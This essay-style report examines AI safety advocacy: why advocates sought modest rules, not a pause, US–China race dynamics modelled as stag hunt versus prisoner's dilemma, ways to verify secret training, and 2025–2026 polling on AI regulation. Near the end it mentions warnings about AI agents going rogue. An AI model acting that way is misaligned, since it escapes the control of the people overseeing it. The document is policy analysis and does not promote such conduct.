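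So the first part of the charge was right about some prominent people but wrong about others. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who was friendly with many of those accused, replied that they didn't hold the exact belief that Leahy and Alfour attributed to them, because many thought measures short of a pause could bring the risk of catastrophe below 10%. He said that if he ran the United States, he would slow AI down considerably but mostly want to impose safety standards similar to the scaling policies.

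Feasibility was one reason Karnofsky and Christiano did not campaign for the pause they described. Christiano thought governments were unlikely to adopt one without much clearer evidence of danger. Karnofsky thought people disagreed too much about the risks to form a big coalition behind it. These first-hand statements, made at the time by people with influence over what the field asked for, are the best evidence in the record that judgments of infeasibility shaped its demands.

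Another of their reasons was that a campaign for a full pause might produce a bad partial one. Christiano worried that if only Western countries stopped large training runs, chips would pile up, progress would be faster afterwards, and some development would move to countries with laxer rules. Karnofsky thought a moratorium passed by Congress with broad public support would probably be good, but that one imposed by executive order, and likely to be reversed by the next president, would be bad. Greenblatt said that an adequate pause would mean asking chipmakers such as Nvidia to mostly shut down. He added that international agreement would be hard to get, and another commenter, Daniel Filan, replied that nobody would get it without at least telling people they wanted it.

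Christiano and Karnofsky both denied that scaling policies were a substitute for regulation. Christiano wrote that he would have significant reservations about the policies if he thought they made regulation harder to pass, and that he had mostly promoted them where the likely alternative was doing less. Karnofsky saw them as a compromise, since someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away will not support a pause now but might agree that a company should pause if its model fails a specified test. He hoped that such agreements would create a wider coalition for conditional pauses and that stricter laws would follow.

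Karnofsky acknowledged the risk that governments would copy the companies' policies into law and stop there. He thought the risk was low, because politicians with strong public support for tougher rules would treat the industry's standard as a minimum. This assumes that the support would arise even if the people most likely to lead it were busy promoting the compromise. He also disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic, which had just adopted a scaling policy, and that he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

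The last part of the charge, that all this made a pause look like a fringe idea, has the weakest support. Leahy and Alfour reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had described a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position, and that they kept hearing the same from others. They named no politician who had dropped the idea as a result. Still, two of their opponents partly agreed with them. Karnofsky admitted that people could mistake his lack of advocacy for opposition to things he supported. Greenblatt agreed that ARC should have said its preference for a middle course was open to dispute, though he doubted the omission mattered much.

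### Whether silence misleads

Some readers of the essay objected to the word "lying", saying that leaving something out is not a lie. The follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, treats that argument as an evasion. Others defended second-best requests as ordinary politics. After reading Leahy and Gabe, one person who worked in animal advocacy thought their rule would forbid all compromise, and doubted that other social movements would have achieved anything under it.

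Hubinger argued that people should be open about the dangers of AI but should not have to endorse a pause. By comparison, he thought climate scientists had helped their cause by calling climate change a real risk, but that pressing them to say that shrinking the economy would solve it had hurt the cause, even though a magic button that halved consumption probably would solve it. Hubinger did not think that trying to get governments to enact a generic pause was good policy, so his willingness to press a pause button is weak evidence of what he would want from Congress.

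Some people in policy jobs may not have been open about the dangers either. Eli Tyre, who had interviewed some of them while evaluating grants, commented on Leahy and Alfour's essay that many said only true things but left out those that sounded too extreme. For example, they argued for regulation by warning that AI could help someone build a biological weapon, which was only part of what they believed. Tyre cautioned that he was far from policy work. If he was right, lawmakers were hearing arguments for modest rules from people whose full views supported much stronger ones.

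### The case for asking for less

The day before the essay appeared, Clare (2023), in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, drew a lesson from people who oppose new housing near their homes. They ask for homes that are affordable, attractive to existing residents and harmless to wildlife, which is hard to argue with, and rarely say they are against building. Clare suggested that AI campaigners could similarly demand that companies be barred from releasing powerful new models unless they can show the models are safe.

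Clare's advice is more about presentation than about asking for less. A rule that keeps a model off the market until its developer proves it safe is strong regulation, and as one reader pointed out, it amounts to a pause if nobody yet knows how to prove safety. An advocate who followed the advice would avoid the word "pause" but could still ask for most of what it means.

Other arguments do favour weaker rules, or at least keeping quiet about stronger ones. Opponents of a reporting bill can quote an advocate's public support for a pause to suggest that the bill's real aim is to give up America's lead in AI. Outspoken advocates may also lose access to officials and international institutions. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) is mostly a plea for more outspoken advocacy, but its author, who runs the think tank CeSIA, concedes that officials invite CeSIA to technical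 and diplomatic meetings partly because it looks like a serious organisation, and that international institutions keep pure campaign groups at a distance. This concession is more persuasive than it would be from someone defending their own caution.

A contributor to *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* used to make much the same complaint as Leahy and Alfour, but became more sympathetic to insiders after moving to Washington. Her account fits two explanations. She may have learned how policy gets made, and she may have come to share the outlook of the people around her, as in the simulations by Gavrilets and colleagues, where attitudes drift towards public behaviour.

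Cautious advocates also fear that AI safety will become a partisan cause. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI made companies report the results of some safety tests, and President Trump revoked it in 2025. Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, thought AI safety advocates had been careless to rely on an order that only one party supported. He noted that a company could have reported that its model seemed risky and then released it anyway. So this was light regulation, and it met partisan opposition all the same. Green-Lowe's remedy was to find sponsors in both parties, which an advocate could try with a strong bill or a weak one. (He also found Republican staff in 2025 fairly open to reducing catastrophic risks, and mostly waiting to hear the administration's position.)

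The best practical argument for modest demands is that some of them became law. California's governor vetoed the more demanding SB 1047 in 2024, but the state enacted SB 53, a disclosure law, a year later. Anyone who thinks strong rules were feasible has to explain why SB 53 succeeded where SB 1047 failed. But SB 53's passage doesn't show whether strong rules were feasible, because the weak bill in the model passes either way.

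### Advocates who did not want a pause

Many people asked for less than a pause because they thought a pause would do harm. *AI pause will likely backfire*, part of a 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that alignment researchers learn by testing their ideas on increasingly powerful models, and that a pause would leave them with models they could already align fairly well.

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* shows even more clearly that modest demands need not be signs of pessimism about feasibility. Its author opposed campaigning for a pause partly because the campaign might work. Some moratoriums on technology are soon lifted, while others become permanent bans. The author considered an indefinite pause on AI somewhat plausible, thought that pushing for a generic pause would make it more likely, and expected it to be worse than no pause at all.

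By 2026 some critics rejected a pause as policy as well as on political grounds. Clare had allowed that it might be good policy, but Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue* (2026), called it "bad policy and worse politics". Leicht's piece appeared shortly after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building data centres. According to a reply, *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* (2026), people propose a pause because they consider Leicht's milder measures inadequate. These people resemble the 10 groups in the model that always back the strong bill.

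### The view that the whole strategy failed

Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay in *Palladium* magazine, argues that persuading governments to take AI risk seriously would make things worse, whereas the debate so far assumes it would help. In this account, people who warned that AI could become supremely powerful mostly inspired others to build it. Donors and investors from their movement helped fund DeepMind, the movement's arguments inspired OpenAI's founders, and Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Landau-Taylor expects a government that hears the same warnings to develop AI for its military.

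If so, asking for more and asking for less are both mistakes, since both involve telling officials how powerful AI could be. One commenter on Leahy and Alfour's essay, however, argued that campaigners owed much of their credibility to the heads of leading AI companies, who had publicly acknowledged the danger. Without the movement's influence, the commenter suggested, companies whose leaders dismissed the subject might have led the field. A second commenter doubted this, arguing that researchers would have become worried anyway once they saw what the systems could do.

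Landau-Taylor also gives some support to Leahy and Alfour. He writes that most of the movement's members consider a pause desirable but impractical. This is one person's impression, but he has known some of the movement's leaders since at least 2013. He has little sympathy with the movement and no interest in flattering either side of its internal argument.

His essay also suggests another reason no united campaign for strong rules appeared. Some members of the movement wanted AI models to pass safety benchmarks, while others thought benchmarks gave false comfort. Some wanted export controls to keep the West ahead of China, while others wanted a treaty with China. The groups in the model agree on which bill they would like. If real groups did not, more optimism would not have been enough to unite them.

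### The case for asking for more

Nate Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about advanced AI for two decades. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he urges people to say what they really believe about the danger, loudly and often, even if they work in AI policy. He argues that listeners notice a speaker's embarrassment, so someone who sounds ashamed of fearing extinction teaches others to find that fear shameful.

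In the discussion that followed, Soares suggested that people who would feel uncomfortable saying something radical may mistake their discomfort for a sign that it would be badly received. If they do raise the idea, they do so apologetically, get a cool response, and conclude that the idea itself is unacceptable. He had been meeting congressional staff since 2023 and said that elected officials were often receptive in ways that surprised onlookers. One critic replied that politicians had become more open almost entirely because AI had become more capable. More people were also speaking bluntly during those years, so anecdotes cannot show how much each contributed.

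Soares mainly asked for candour, which is compatible with a modest request. But he also thought that a bill should openly address extinction if that was what its supporters feared. He recalled recommending this for one California bill even though he expected it to make the bill less likely to pass. He thought it would improve the public conversation, which in the model's terms means he put a high value on a good defeat.

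Green-Lowe complained about the allocation of money and staff. In 2025 he estimated that the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates worked in American AI governance, or about 3.6 researchers per advocate. He compared this to a building site with more surveyors than carpenters, because research on AI policy changes little until someone takes it to a decision-maker.

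To get these figures, he went through the public websites of organisations he knew, with some help from LinkedIn, and sorted people by job title. He counted a "fellow" or "policy analyst" as a researcher and a "government relations associate" as an advocate. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups, and made what he called snap judgments about who worked on AI governance. He has not published the list, partly because some of the organisations prefer to pass as mainstream think tanks. He was confident that the true ratio was between 3 and 4.

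Green-Lowe left out the 10 people at his own organisation, which most of the field's large donors had declined to fund. If all 10 had counted as advocates, there would have been about 3.1 researchers per advocate. Many researchers also brief officials, so he assumed that they spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as effective at it as professionals. That still left nearly three researchers per advocate. The imbalance is therefore probably real, at least under his definitions.

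But the ratio does not show what the advocates were asking for. They could all have been promoting anything from disclosure laws to a ban. Green-Lowe's own minimum was a fairly mild requirement that a company consult someone else, such as an insurer, an auditor or a regulator, before releasing a billion-dollar model. Hiring more advocates would increase the amount of advocacy without necessarily making its demands stronger.

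*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* repeats the figure of 3.6 and adds evidence from inside the field. Around ten civil society organisations, most of which had signed a public call for "red lines" that AI must not cross, drafted a joint submission to an international consultation. The final draft named no specific risk. The organisations wanted it to gain them access to officials, and feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the whole submission. CeSIA debated for two weeks, asked the others to name the risks, and finally sent its own submission. CeSIA had also removed the page about risks from its own website to look more institutional, which the author now regrets.

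This is the closest the written record comes to showing a group that privately took extreme risks seriously but left them out because of a guess about its audience. The author heads an organisation that would benefit if funders moved money into advocacy, but the story also reflects badly on CeSIA. Checking whether the guess was right would require knowing how officials responded to each submission.

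The same essay reports that only one of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI mentioned "takeover", and that fewer than 1% explicitly mentioned risks to humanity's existence. The author interprets this as self-censorship. However, the count relied on exact phrases, and a reader who rechecked the submissions found that about 7% raised some fear of losing control of AI. More than 200 called for red lines. Most of the organisations were probably not censoring themselves, but had never thought much about extinction.

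According to the essay, industry also had seven times as many meetings about AI with senior European Commission officials in 2023 as civil society did. More advocates could narrow that gap, but the companies would still have their money and economic importance, whatever advocates believed about their chances.

### Telling pessimism from preference

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people defending a position, and the most important claims, about what others privately wanted, are second-hand. Karnofsky and Christiano are exceptions, but they are only two people, and each gave several reasons for not campaigning, which better evidence would have to separate.

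Confidential interviews could help distinguish people who don't ask for a pause in AI development because they think it can't pass from people who don't want one. A researcher might ask advocates, funders and congressional staff which AI policy they would choose if it were up to them, how likely it would be to pass with a full campaign behind it, and what they have actually asked for. The most useful question would be what they would ask for if that chance doubled, because this should lead people held back by pessimism to ask for more but should not change the requests of people who dislike pauses. To test for pluralistic ignorance, the interviewer could also ask how many colleagues they think share their preference and compare the guesses with the real answers.

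Funding records could show whether pessimism affected people's actions as well as their statements. According to the political-will essay, AI safety leaders surveyed at a summit in February 2026 ranked advocacy, policy and governance as their top priorities. Grant databases would show whether funding matched those priorities, and how much of it went to groups seeking strong rules. Rejected applications would be even more informative. The essay leaves open whether the Center for AI Policy's donors thought its bill could not pass, doubted the bill's merits, or thought the organisation was badly run.

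Internal documents are useful because people wrote them before they knew the outcome. Successive drafts of a submission could show who removed a demand and what reason they gave. A 2023 memo that described a pause as desirable but hopeless would be better evidence than an advocate's recollection from 2026, when they might want to seem far-sighted or consistent.

How advocates responded when the political odds changed is also evidence of why they had asked for less. Elmore contrasts what the Berkeley experts told her with later signs of change, such as former senator Mitt Romney calling extinction risk from AI the country's most urgent priority. By 2026, members of Congress were also proposing bans and moratoriums. An advocate who had asked for less only because nobody in power would consider more should have raised their demands at that point. One who kept asking for reporting rules may have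 wanted nothing stronger, or may have thought that a proposed ban was still far from becoming law.

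## Claims that rival countries would never agree to restrain AI

Perhaps the most common reason for calling strong AI rules infeasible is that a rival country would ignore them and race ahead. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that members of Congress who call for a pause still face the objection that it would help China. A Chinese official could say the same about the United States. If each government races because it expects the other to, both forecasts come true. They are self-fulfilling only if each government would have held back had it expected the other to do so.

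### Two games

Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to restrain AI development or race, without knowing what the other will do. Each gets 3 points if both restrain and 1 if both race. If only one restrains, it gets 0 and the other gets 2.

A government that thinks the other will show restraint with probability *q* expects 3*q* points from restraint and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, from racing. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 3*q* ≥ 1 + *q*, or when *q* is at least one half. If each government thinks the other is 60% likely to show restraint, both do so and get 3 points each, but at 40% both race and get 1, even though both would prefer mutual restraint. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but may each leave to chase a hare.

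Now suppose racing alone pays 4 instead of 2. Racing is then worth 4*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 3*q*, which is always one point more than restraint. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each government would race even if it were certain that the other would show restraint, so the belief that the rival will race is simply correct.

| One country's choice | Other restrains | Other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
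| Race, in the stag hunt | 2 | 1 |
| Race, in the prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 1 |

Distrust can cause the race only if both countries have the stag hunt's payoffs. If the United States would get a payoff of 4 from racing alone, it will race, and China will race in response even if it would have preferred an agreement. An American who predicts that China will race could therefore be right because of what the United States wants.

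Inspections can make an agreement workable in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each country has a probability *d* of catching a secret race early enough to join it, in which case both get 1. A country that cheats while the other restrains itself then expects 4(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 4 − 3*d*. This is no better than the 3 from restraint once *d* reaches one third. Each government needs 50% confidence that the other will restrain itself when *d* = 50%, the same as in the stag hunt, but only 12.5% when *d* = 80%.

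Whether rival countries would agree to restrain AI depends mainly on how much a country would gain by racing while its rival held back, and how likely the rival would be to notice in time to respond. The gain depends on how long a lead lasts, what it is worth militarily and economically, and whether the leader could control what it had built. Governments act on their own estimates of these things, so one that fears losing control of advanced AI sees less to gain from building it first than one that expects to control it and gain a decisive advantage.

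### Whether talk of a race produces one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made an early case against race language in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They warned that, even without a real race, such language could encourage people to cut corners on safety and make a race more likely. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) challenges the story of an AI race between the United States and China. In the stag hunt, every speech about beating the other country gives that country a reason to lower its estimate of *q*, the probability that its rival will cooperate.

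*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples of appeals to competition with China. OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that the United States would lose the race to China without it. The House of Representatives passed the ban in 2025, but Congress did not enact it. Companies that favour some regulation make similar appeals. Anthropic wrote in a paper with two scenarios for 2028 that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up.

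Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the resulting policy of giving up safety oversight in order to win the "Regulation Sacrifice". He accepts the goal of national security for the sake of argument, but says deregulation would serve it only if three assumptions held: deregulation would produce a lasting lead, regulation would substantially slow innovation, and the extra speed would make the country safer. He rejects all three. Against the first, he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

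That figure can support either side. If leads vanish within months, a country gains less by racing alone, which brings the payoffs closer to those of a stag hunt. But a country with a small lead could also lose it through a short delay. Abiri's argument is stronger against scrapping modest safety rules, which might delay a developer by a few weeks, than for a pause lasting years.

He also thinks the idea survives because it is useful to companies that dislike oversight and to politicians who want a simple story. Some who say that China will never hold back may therefore not have studied the question. But his examples don't show that American speeches made China race, since governments in a prisoner's dilemma would give the same speeches. Chinese planning documents that cited American statements as a reason to speed up would be better evidence.

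Appeals for restraint can also meet distrust. After Anthropic called in June 2026 for leading laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed to go public only days earlier.

### Koonin's case that the obstacles are real

The physicist Steven Koonin, a former under secretary at the US Department of Energy, thinks the obstacles would remain no matter how people talked about them. In *Regulating AI Development*, a paper for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, Koonin (2026) accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders. He doubts that they can restrain its development worldwide, for three reasons.

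Inspectors can look for enrichment plants and uranium, but Koonin sees nothing comparable in AI. Companies can buy the chips, researchers publish the methods, and anyone with a model's files can copy them in seconds. He writes that training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers looks the same from outside as running a weather forecast.

Koonin's second reason is national self-interest. Countries signed climate agreements and then missed or abandoned their targets when the costs became clear. AI also brings military power, so a country that kept its word while a rival cheated would lose security as well as money. Koonin expects democracies to comply visibly and authoritarian states to comply only when it suits them. In his view, the incentive to cheat would grow as AI became more decisive in war, so this prisoner's dilemma would get worse over time.

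Third, AI has civilian uses, such as better cancer tests, that nuclear weapons lack. Doctors, farmers and software developers would all lose something if AI stopped improving, and Koonin doubts that any administration could resist them for long.

He concludes that a comprehensive treaty is futile but supports narrow agreements on issues like AI-designed biological weapons and attacks on nuclear command systems. The historian Niall Ferguson, writing for the same institution, drew the opposite lesson from the Cold War and called for a US–China détente based on AI arms control.

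Koonin's examples from climate and weapons treaties are good evidence that governments cheat when they benefit from it. But when he lists what a country gains at the frontier, he does not subtract the chance that it loses control of its own systems, which is the main reason people want a pause. He also recommends that the United States make leadership in AI a goal in itself. That is sensible if the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt, China would have less reason to hold back if it saw that America was determined to lead. Koonin's forecast would then come true partly because Washington had followed his advice.

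### Checking for secret training

The 70-billion-parameter example makes verification look harder than it is for the most advanced models. Training one of those may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, according to *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper (Barnett, 2026). Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, and a handful of factories make nearly all the best chips, so inspectors could count and visit these sites.

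How well they could do it is uncertain. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of a 2026 paper, estimates that a pause could be enforced as long as dangerous training needs more than about 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. But the paper warns that inspectors could not completely rule out hidden sites even ten times that size. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that monitoring known chips cannot stop a country from improving its methods and training models in a secret data centre. So Koonin is right that nobody can offer certainty, but an agreement may not need it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a one-in-three chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to remove the gain from cheating.

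A proposal from November 2026 is meant to make cheating harder by changing the chips. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, describes a "hardwired pause" that he worked out with a team of 26 researchers. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones. A government that stole or smuggled these chips could use them for existing AI but not to build anything more capable. To race in secret, it would have to hide many older chips or covertly manufacture new ones, which Krueger thinks would be extremely difficult.

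The plan also partly addresses Koonin's worry about lost benefits, because hospitals and companies could keep using approved models, though they would still give up whatever better models might have offered.

Krueger, who founded a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, says governments could locate more than 99.9% of existing chips. The rest could still matter. If the world had the equivalent of 10 million H100s, 0.1% of them would be 10,000, about the number that *Is a pause enforceable?* treats as the limit. Training on scattered chips is harder than training on a single cluster, but researchers are getting better at linking distant sites.

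Krueger says the plan works without trusting China. China would still have to consent, or be pressured into complying, because someone has to find and control the chips already there. Better hardware makes it easier to check whether a government is keeping an agreement, but does not give it a reason to enter one.

### How delay could make the pessimists right

Barnett lists 15 developments that could make it harder for governments to restrain AI if they decided to do so some years from now. He classes five as almost impossible to reverse, including progress in training methods and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. He classes four as reversible, including states' refusal to accept inspections.

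Better training methods reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power required falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 10,000 in about two years at the slow end, or about seven months at the fast end. Anyone breaking an agreement could then use a cluster small enough to hide. Once a dangerous model exists, its owner cannot prove to a rival that no copies remain, even after deleting all of them.

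A judgment of infeasibility can also fulfil itself by causing delay. Suppose two governments do not negotiate in 2026 because each wrongly assumes the other would refuse inspections. By 2029, chips may have spread and training may need so few of them that inspections no longer work. The obstacle would then be structural, but the earlier pessimism would have helped to create it.

Delay might also help negotiations. Barnett thinks leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive inspections today but could accept them if they came to see the alternative as a race to catastrophe. He points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union allowed invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. A serious AI accident could also increase support for inspections. However, the means of checking compliance might disappear just as governments become willing to agree to it.

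Barnett works for an organisation that wants AI development halted, but his immediate recommendations are mild. He recommends that governments track AI chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, fund monitoring technology and exchange information about large data centres. Someone who gives a treaty a 10% chance could support all of this as a precaution that requires little of governments.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that mutual restraint works only if each country can react in time when the other secretly advances. If both keep adding computing power during a pause, a secret project would take less time to reach the frontier at which AI development was paused. For instance, a project that would have needed ten months at the start might need only five once its computing power had doubled. In terms of the games, *d* falls during the pause, and an agreement that was stable when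 signed could become a prisoner's dilemma again. Limits on new chips would slow this decline.

### What the governments have agreed

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, both governments published commitments to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting in or by November, and to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are almost identical. The American version refers to "super intelligence", which is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Neither passage limits what either country may build or provides for inspections.

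The leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without describing any, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

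On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a broader deal, the "Manchester Compact", which his government will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to his office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. As described so far, most of this is closer to light regulation than to a pause. The United States and China both belong to the G20 and so would take part in the talks, but neither has signed up to the compact.

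The two rivals have agreed in writing to talk and to set up a channel for incidents, but not to slow down, count chips or let inspectors in. This is weak evidence about whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because governments in one would also agree to talk, which requires them to give up little. An offer by either government to open its data centres to the other's inspectors would be stronger evidence.

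### Trying while expecting to fail

Dario Amodei, who had called in September for slower AI development, wrote on 30 November that pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), were that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely. A week later he said he would be open to a verifiable pause if it was "truly global" and included China. He called the chance of China joining "very low" but added "we should try" (AsiaOne, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does*, 2026).

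The two statements can be reconciled, because a pause that included China would remove Amodei's first objection. They also show that someone can think an agreement is unlikely and still support trying for one. If governments took the advice to try, his pessimism would do little to bring about the failure he expects.

He instead expects democracies to slow their own companies while using export controls and tighter security to hold China back. He also thinks China may limit its own development because advanced AI could threaten the Communist Party's power. If so, racing alone is worth less to Beijing than most American pessimists assume. Export controls could make racing less valuable still and a deal more attractive. But they could also convince Chinese leaders that the United States means to win, which in a stag hunt would make them race.

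In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants the United States to pause AI research before negotiating with China, partly to show China that it is serious. This is also the position of his organisation, the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts and policy plans. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without falling behind. Lifland thinks making advanced AI safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so a slowdown by the United States alone would not be enough.

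If the AI race is a stag hunt, a visible American pause could raise China's confidence in American cooperation above one half and start an agreement. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, China would keep racing, and the United States would lose ground until it noticed and resumed. The harm from mistaking a prisoner's dilemma for a stag hunt therefore depends on how quickly American officials could tell what China was doing, and on whether the American lead would last that long.

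## What opinion polls show about support for AI regulation

Most American voters tell pollsters they want AI development to slow down. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults released by Quinnipiac University Poll on 30 September, found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. The survey also offered four options for what American companies should do. Thirty percent of people chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down.

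Other pollsters got similar answers that month. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans want "to slow development but not stop it". AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% of them thought AI was developing too quickly. The share was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

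A gap of 22 points is small by recent American standards. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports a similar gap in a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March, in which 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The Center also asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than President Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the narrowest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy, but it was still wide, so people's loyalty to their party's candidate already affects their views on AI.

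### Support for particular rules

"Independent safety standards" could be strong or light regulation, depending on what happens to a company that fails to meet them. Many polls use even vaguer terms. The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that 81% of likely voters in ten toss-up House districts preferred "regulatory guardrails" and 8% preferred no regulation. In eight states with competitive Senate races, the figures were 81% and 6%. The samples were large, with 2,830 voters in the January district poll and 3,969 in the February state poll. But the institute campaigns for oversight of advanced AI, and people who wanted only labels on AI-generated images could have chosen guardrails.

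Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026) reported in May that only 13% of people who voted for Trump in 2024 wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI. About three in four wanted it either to impose strict regulations or to set broad principles for companies to work out. Because that figure combines two very different options, it doesn't show how many Trump voters would accept a law that lets officials block a model.

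People who want a lot of regulation may not want the government to run it. Verasight surveyed 2,840 registered voters for *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (April 2026). In that survey, 57% said the government should regulate AI significantly, 34% wanted some regulation and 9% wanted very little. But when asked who should be primarily responsible for the safety of AI, 43% named the companies that develop it, 28% the government and 26% an independent body.

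The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked about more specific rules. It gave 1,202 adults a briefing on each proposal and the strongest arguments for and against it, which experts from both sides had reviewed, and only then asked for a verdict. Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives these results for AI that makes decisions about people's lives, for example in hiring or health care:

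- 79% would require it to pass a government test before anyone could use it.
- 78% would let the government audit it and make the company fix any problems.
- 74% would make companies disclose how they trained it if the government asked.

The strongest of these rules was at least as popular as the weakest, so the survey doesn't support advocates who ask only for disclosure because they think voters would not accept more. However, the survey did not cover the most capable general-purpose models, and a test that keeps one hiring program off the market is a much smaller restriction than a halt to AI development.

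### How wording and timing change the answer

Pollsters have often asked Americans whether AI is developing too fast, so comparing their results is a good way to test how much the answers depend on who asks. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey. Blue Rose Research (2026) polled 6,594 people through online panels in March. Politico's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026) gives a figure for April, and Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an Economist/YouGov poll from May. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports the September AP-NORC poll and also gives the share who thought the pace was about right.

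| Poll, 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Blue Rose Research, March | 57% | 26% | 2% | 15% |
| Politico, April | 44% | – | – | – |
| Economist/YouGov, May | 71% | – | – | – |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

The 27-point rise in alarm between the April and May figures is more likely to come from differences in the wording, the answer options and the people interviewed than from a real change in opinion. The other polls make such a large change in one month hard to believe.

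Even the apparent stability between February and September is uncertain, because Pew recorded 16% as not sure, while AP-NORC's three answers account for 99% of respondents. Among people who gave an opinion, the share saying "too fast" was 75% for Pew and 65% for AP-NORC. Concern might therefore have held steady or fallen, depending on what Pew's undecided respondents would have said if pressed. Repeating the same question measures change better. Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more good or harm in people's daily lives, and the answers hardly changed.

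The lowest support for slowing AI comes from *Public Perspectives on AI Governance* (2025), a survey led by Claire Short and Stephen Casper, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They asked 300 working-class adults in California, Illinois and New York about 18 proposals in March 2025. Labelling AI-generated content was the most popular, with 91% support. Slowing the overall pace of AI development was the least popular, with 38%, and the only one without a majority. Eighteen months later, 77% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose slowing down or stopping.

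Chance explains little of that difference, since the margin of error on a figure of 38% is about 5.5 points for a random sample of 300. The choice of states probably doesn't explain it either. All three lean Democratic, and conservatives in Short and Casper's sample were less keen on regulation than liberals, so a national sample would probably have been less supportive. Working-class people may differ from other adults in relevant ways, but the difference would have to be enormous to explain the gap.

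Large majorities already favoured caution before September 2026, by which time calls for a slowdown from the heads of leading AI companies and warnings about AI agents going rogue could have changed people's minds. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 open letter, commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults in which just under two-thirds backed an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. In December, *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development.

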